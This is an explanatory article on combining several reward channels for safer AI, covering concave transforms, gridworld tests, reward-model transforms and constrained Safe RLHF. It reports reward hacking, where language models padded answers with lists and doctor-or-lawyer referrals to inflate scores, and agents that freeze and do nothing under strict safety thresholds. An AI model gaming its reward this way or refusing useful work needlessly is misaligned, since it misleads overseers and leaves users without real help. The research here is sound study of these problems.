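$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

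The table applies both rules to the five options from the opening example.

| Option | Values | Sum | MORE | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both | (4, 3) | **7** | **−0.07** | **3.00** |
| Help a little | (1, 1) | 2 | −0.74 | 1.39 |
| Do nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Help one, harm the other | (6, −5) | 1 | −148.4 | −145.5 |
| Harm both | (−6, −8) | −14 | −3,384 | −3,382 |

Doing nothing scores far above (6, −5) under both curves, unlike under the sum. For losses, the two rules differ only by a constant. For gains, MORE levels off just below zero, while SFELLA keeps rising slowly. The next table shows how large a gain in one channel must be before the agent accepts a given harm in the other rather than doing nothing.

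| Harm | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain needed, sum | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain needed, SFELLA | 0.91 | 4.6 | 594 | 194 million |
| Gain needed, MORE | 1.05 | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough |

Under MORE, no gain can outweigh a harm above 0.69. Its drawback is that it is nearly insensitive to changes in a channel that is doing well. A fall from 10 to 6 lowers the transformed value by 0.002 under MORE and by 0.45 under SFELLA. MORE's curve still slopes slightly there, but a learner with noisy estimates may not detect the difference.

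These exchange rates depend on the zero point and on the units. Under SFELLA, only a gain of about $10^{64}$ outweighs a harm of 5, but if a designer adds 10 to every value, a gain of 9.2 is enough. This particular shift doesn't change MORE's rankings, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. Changing the units affects both rules. If the designer measures the second channel in units ten times as large, (6, −5) becomes (6, −0.5), and both rules prefer it to doing nothing.

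### Tests in four small worlds

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a priority rule, under which the agent first brings a safety objective up to a set level and only then pursues the task. They took the priority rule and four gridworlds from earlier work by Peter Vamplew's group. In BreakableBottles, an agent delivers two bottles and risks dropping one if it carries both at once. UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Sokoban, the agent must move a box out of its path without pushing it into a corner. In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut through two doors but should close them behind it.

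The final score combined both objectives. It deducted 50 points for a bottle left on the way, 25 for each wall touching the box and 10 for an open door. The table gives the average score over 5,000 episodes of learning, repeated 100 times. Bold marks the best result in each row.

| World | Plain sum | Sum, safety weighted 100 times | Priority rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 6.05 | 1.81 | **6.54** |
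| Doors | −0.47 | 3.95 | 3.87 | **4.38** |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | **10.86** | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| UnbreakableBottles | **28.76** | 27.42 | 27.09 | 27.99 |

SFELLA learned faster than the priority rule in three of the four worlds. Once learning finished, the best of the new rules and the priority rule scored almost the same. In Sokoban, SFELLA did badly until the researchers multiplied the safety reward by 10, which raised its score to 10.92. Multiplying the reward by 100 lowered SFELLA's scores to 3.76 in Sokoban and −3.49 in BreakableBottles.

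The table's second column, from the same rescaling tests, weakens the case for the curve. A plain sum with a heavy weight on safety came close to SFELLA in three worlds and beat it by 21 points in Sokoban. Each world has only one or two kinds of harm, of a fixed size, so a single weight can account for them adequately. A curve should help more when harms vary widely in size, which these worlds didn't test.

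In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues applied the curve to each step's reward instead of to the agent's estimate of its total future reward. SFELLA then no longer beat the priority rule in BreakableBottles and did much worse than it in Doors. This choice can greatly change the penalty for repeated harm. The penalty for ten steps with a harm of 1 each is 17 points if SFELLA transforms each step, and 22,025 if it transforms the total of −10.

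A third experiment rounded values before transforming them, to create flat regions. In BreakableBottles, SFELLA scored 6.61 when the researchers rounded the safety value to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 when they rounded it to the nearest whole number, and 1.39 when they rounded it to the nearest 100. At that last setting every possible harm rounds to zero, and the agent did no better than one using the plain sum. This is direct evidence that a learner does worse when different degrees of harm get the same score. However, rounding the safety value to whole numbers helped slightly in UnbreakableBottles.

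Smith and colleagues also tried a rule called SEBA, which subtracts the square of the safety value from the task value. SEBA works as intended only if the safety value is never positive, because above zero the squared term penalises improvement. The test worlds did not meet this condition because they rewarded changes in safety, so picking up a dropped bottle counted as positive. SEBA scored within 0.1 of the plain sum in all four worlds.

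### Good on every count

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a concave curve for reward models from a definition of success. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. If $r$ is the answer's score and $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's, the usual model of preferences gives this a probability of

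$$p = \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reference score cancels the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores for that prompt. Zero now means "as good as the reference".

Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward. If the developer sets $u = \log p$, this factor is $p^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model therefore writes what the original model would write if someone kept only its good answers. For several reward models, Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores:

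$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}) = \log\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)$$

The product is the probability that the answer is good on every criterion, if people's judgements on each criterion are independent for a given prompt and answer. Multiplication is safe here because probabilities are never negative.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another has 99% and 45%. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The transformed sum favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8, because its probabilities multiply to 0.81 and the second's to about 0.45. This ranking holds even if the two judgements aren't independent, because the first answer is good on both counts at least 80% of the time and the second at most 45%. In closer cases, the ranking can depend on whether they are independent.

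The derivative in each channel is $1 - p$. It approaches 1 for very bad answers and 0 for very good ones, so training concentrates on the channels with low values. With references at zero, the five options score −0.07, −0.63, −1.39, −5.01 and −14.00, the same order as under SFELLA. But severe harms lower the score far less than under SFELLA, and making one severe harm a point worse is almost fully offset by making another a point better. For example, (−5, −9) scores −14.01, nearly the same as (−6, −8).

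The curve also weakens the incentive for *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward model's score without improving the answer. If an answer beats the reference 99% of the time, raising that to 99.9% makes the answer ten times as likely under the raw score but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such answers apart.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was an answer better than about 85% of the model's own. Models trained on raw scores increasingly wrote lists, which made their answers seem helpful, and told users to consult a doctor or lawyer, which made the answers seem harmless. Models trained on transformed scores did this much less and produced fewer answers with very low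 or suspiciously high scores.

When two rewards were combined, an answer counted as a win if it beat the original model's median on both. Training on the sum of transformed rewards produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum of raw scores, even when training had barely changed the model. Reward hacking is rare at that stage, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the way the transformed sum combines the two rewards. A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences judged the answers, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

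The method needed both parts to work. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve changed nothing, as theory predicts for a single reward. Applying the curve with zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the reward untransformed.

The later paper *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) drops the logarithm and uses the probability $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ itself as the reward, averaged over several reference answers. The method applies to a single reward, and adding several such rewards would bring back a nearly flat region for severe harm. With references at zero, (6, −5) scores 1.004 and doing nothing scores 1, so the agent would choose the harm. The logarithm prevents this because the penalty keeps growing as a channel gets worse.

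In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy for each reward and one more on failures, then steer the combined model away from the failures. To detect failure on any one reward, they pass each reward's advantage through the sigmoid function $\sigma$ and take the geometric mean of the results. An answer with advantages of −3, 1 and 1 scores 0.29, well below the 0.5 of an average answer. The ordinary mean of the three sigmoid values would be 0.50, so the failure would go undetected.

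On one test of helpfulness and safety, the method averaged 3.41, compared with 3.26 for summing the rewards and 3.25 for multiplying them. Most of the difference may come from keeping the policies separate. In tool-use tests, removing the failure policy lowered accuracy only from 36.2% to 34.8% on one measure and from 53.5% to 52.8% on another.

### A limit on harm

Instead of pricing harm, a developer can forbid more than a certain amount of it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train one model to score helpfulness and a separate *cost model* to score harm. People compare pairs of answers for each quality separately, so they don't have to decide how much harm a helpful answer can justify. They also label each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model $C$ learns by minimising

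$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two answers in order. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. The labels thus supply the meaningful zero that comparisons alone cannot.

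Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective with an explicit limit $d$:

$$E\big[\,r - \lambda\,(c - d)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, sets how heavily harm is penalised. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, to zero if necessary, while the average is below. At any moment the model is maximising a weighted sum, but training keeps adjusting the weight until the limit holds.

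When the average cost stays below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to zero, which removes the penalty for harm. Suppose the limit is 0 and policy A has an average reward of 5 and an average cost of −6, policy B has 5 and −1, and policy C has 5.1 and −0.1. All three satisfy the limit, so the developer's objective ranks A and B equally and C highest, even though C gives up nearly all the safety margin for 0.1 more reward.

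A limit on the average also lets safe answers pay for harmful ones. Treat the first channel of the opening example as the reward and the second, with its sign reversed, as the cost. "Help both" then has a reward of 4 and a cost of −3, and "help one, harm the other" has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5. The best policy under a limit is usually a mixture of the two:

| Limit on average cost | 5 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
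|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful choices | 100% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

At the limits of 4 and 0, $\lambda$ settles at 0.25, where both options score the same. Even with a limit of 0, the agent harms the second channel more than a third of the time, because helping it at other times lowers the average.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 meet an average limit of 0, although the second is unsafe. They also observed it in a language model whose average cost was already below the limit but which gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training under the average limit made the model no safer.

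Their remedy replaces each cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$ before averaging. Safe answers then count as zero and can't offset harmful ones, so under a limit of 0 the share of harmful choices in the example falls to zero. The number of unsafe answers also fell in the same training comparison. Clipping is safe here because it discards the surplus from safe answers and leaves positive costs, which represent harm, unchanged. The walking robots' setting that replaced negative rewards with zero instead discarded the penalties and kept the positive rewards. Clipping costs still has the limitation that a barely safe answer counts the same as a very safe one.

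Limits have still worked reasonably well in practice. Dai and colleagues put a 7-billion-parameter model through three rounds of training, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful. It also balanced the two goals better than a model trained with a fixed weight on harm. However, Liang and colleagues describe constrained methods as often unstable and hard to optimise.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors that change the limit. One, HC-RLHF, requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety instead of a limit on the expected cost. Another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many safe answers can't offset a few terrible ones.

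### Harm first, everything else second

A *lexicographic* order compares options the way a dictionary orders words. It looks at the most important channel first and turns to the next one only to break ties. With continuous values exact ties are rare, so the second channel would almost never matter. *Thresholded lexicographic ordering*, the priority rule in the gridworld tests, creates ties by capping the first channel at a threshold $T$. The agent picks the option with the highest

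$$\min(x_{\text{safety}},\, T)$$

and chooses among tied options by their value for the task.

Suppose the second channel of the opening example measures safety and the threshold is 0. Helping both, helping a little and doing nothing all meet the threshold, and the agent chooses to help both because that option has the highest value in the first channel. It would not choose (6, −5) even if that option's first value were much higher, because −5 is below the threshold. But if the designer sets the threshold at −5, the option meets it and the agent chooses it. As with a limit on cost, the agent is not penalized for harm that stays within the threshold.

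The rule differs from a limit on average harm in two ways. It compares options at each decision, so a safe choice in one episode doesn't offset a harmful one in another. When no option meets the threshold, it still picks the least harmful one, because the cap doesn't affect values below $T$.

In the gridworlds, the priority rule beat the unweighted sum by 26 points in Sokoban and by 4 in Doors. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that on some problems with side effects, agents with a single reward needed much more tuning to find a safe policy than agents with several. The rescaled sums in Smith and colleagues' tests support a narrower version of this claim, since a plain sum could match the priority rule, but only after someone had found the right weight.

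The rule's main fault is that it can make the agent stop acting. Vamplew's group found that it usually balanced the objectives, but agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of missing the safety threshold was too high. In BreakableBottles, an agent carrying two bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile it crosses. If the threshold allows no expected breakage, every step towards the destination violates it. The agent can't put a bottle down either, so it meets the threshold by standing still indefinitely, whatever the delivery is worth. SFELLA avoids this because a large enough gain can outweigh a small risk. Agents using the priority rule eventually learned not to pick up the second bottle, which is why the two rules scored about the same after training.

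An agent with more objectives is more likely to freeze. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas warn that an agent that judges actions by their worst result among dozens of objectives would usually do nothing, because nearly every action harms something. If an action has a 10% chance of slightly harming each of 30 independent objectives, it has only a 4% chance of harming none of them.

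Doing nothing is sometimes the right response to a serious risk, particularly if the agent can ask a person what to do. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent facing an unfamiliar trade-off should refer it to a responsible human or shut down safely. They also describe a case where there is no time for either, in which a parrot gets loose in an automated factory and flies into the production line. An agent that does nothing in that case lets the harm happen.

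### What a single reward leaves out

David Silver's and Peter Vamplew's groups disagree about whether one reward is enough. Vamplew's claim that no single number can represent a strict order of priority has a short proof. Suppose a score $u$ represents an order that puts safety first and the task second. For every safety level $a$, which can be any real number, $u(a, 1)$ is higher than $u(a, 0)$, which leaves a gap between them. Gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because any outcome with more safety outranks every outcome with less, so each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so $u$ can't exist.

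The proof depends on safety varying by infinitely small degrees. If gains are bounded and there is a smallest possible harm, a sum that gives safety enough weight ranks outcomes the same way as a rule that always puts safety first. Silver and those who agree with him can therefore accept the theorem and still claim that one number is enough in practice.

The stronger objection is that the plain sum discards information the agent may need. (6, −5) and (1, 0) both sum to 1, and an agent that receives only the 1 can't tell that the first involved a serious harm. If its designers later decide that harm in the second channel matters more, the agent has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that receives the channels separately can apply the new rule to what it already knows. It can also explain a choice in terms of the trade-off involved, such as accepting a few seconds' delay to halve the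 risk of hitting someone.

Thresholds create a further problem for a single reward. A safety total can reach its threshold and then fall below it again, so the designer can't calculate the score until the episode ends. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that the agent therefore gets no feedback during the episode and learns slowly. They acknowledge that learning from separate rewards usually takes more computation, and that the difference grows with the number of objectives.

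### Keeping count after deployment

Separate rewards also have a drawback that researchers had overlooked until recently. Under any nonlinear rule, including the product, the right action can depend on what has already happened. SFELLA subtracts 1.7 points for one unit of harm to a channel at 0, but 255 points for the same unit when the channel is at −5. An agent that doesn't know the running total can't weigh the next harm correctly.

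Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that such an agent must therefore keep receiving rewards after training, even if it has stopped learning. An ordinary agent with a single reward doesn't need rewards once it stops learning. This matters for robots, because developers often measure rewards with thermal cameras, motion capture and other equipment that is available only in the laboratory.

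In their example, an agent's first move earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random. It then chooses either (4, 0) or (0, 4), and its score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that knows what it has received picks the opposite reward and always scores 4. An agent that doesn't know guesses right half the time and averages 2.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards. The model predicts the average result of the first move, (2, 2), which doesn't help the agent make the second choice. But if the agent trains with those estimates from the start, it can learn to account for not knowing the actual rewards. When the example includes another route that always yields (3, 3), the agent learns to take it and scores 3.

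The requirement disappears if the environment is fully predictable or if all rewards arrive at the end, as they do for a language model that gets one set of scores for a finished answer. But a delivery robot that may harm the same bystanders several times in a day needs some way to detect those harms for as long as it operates.
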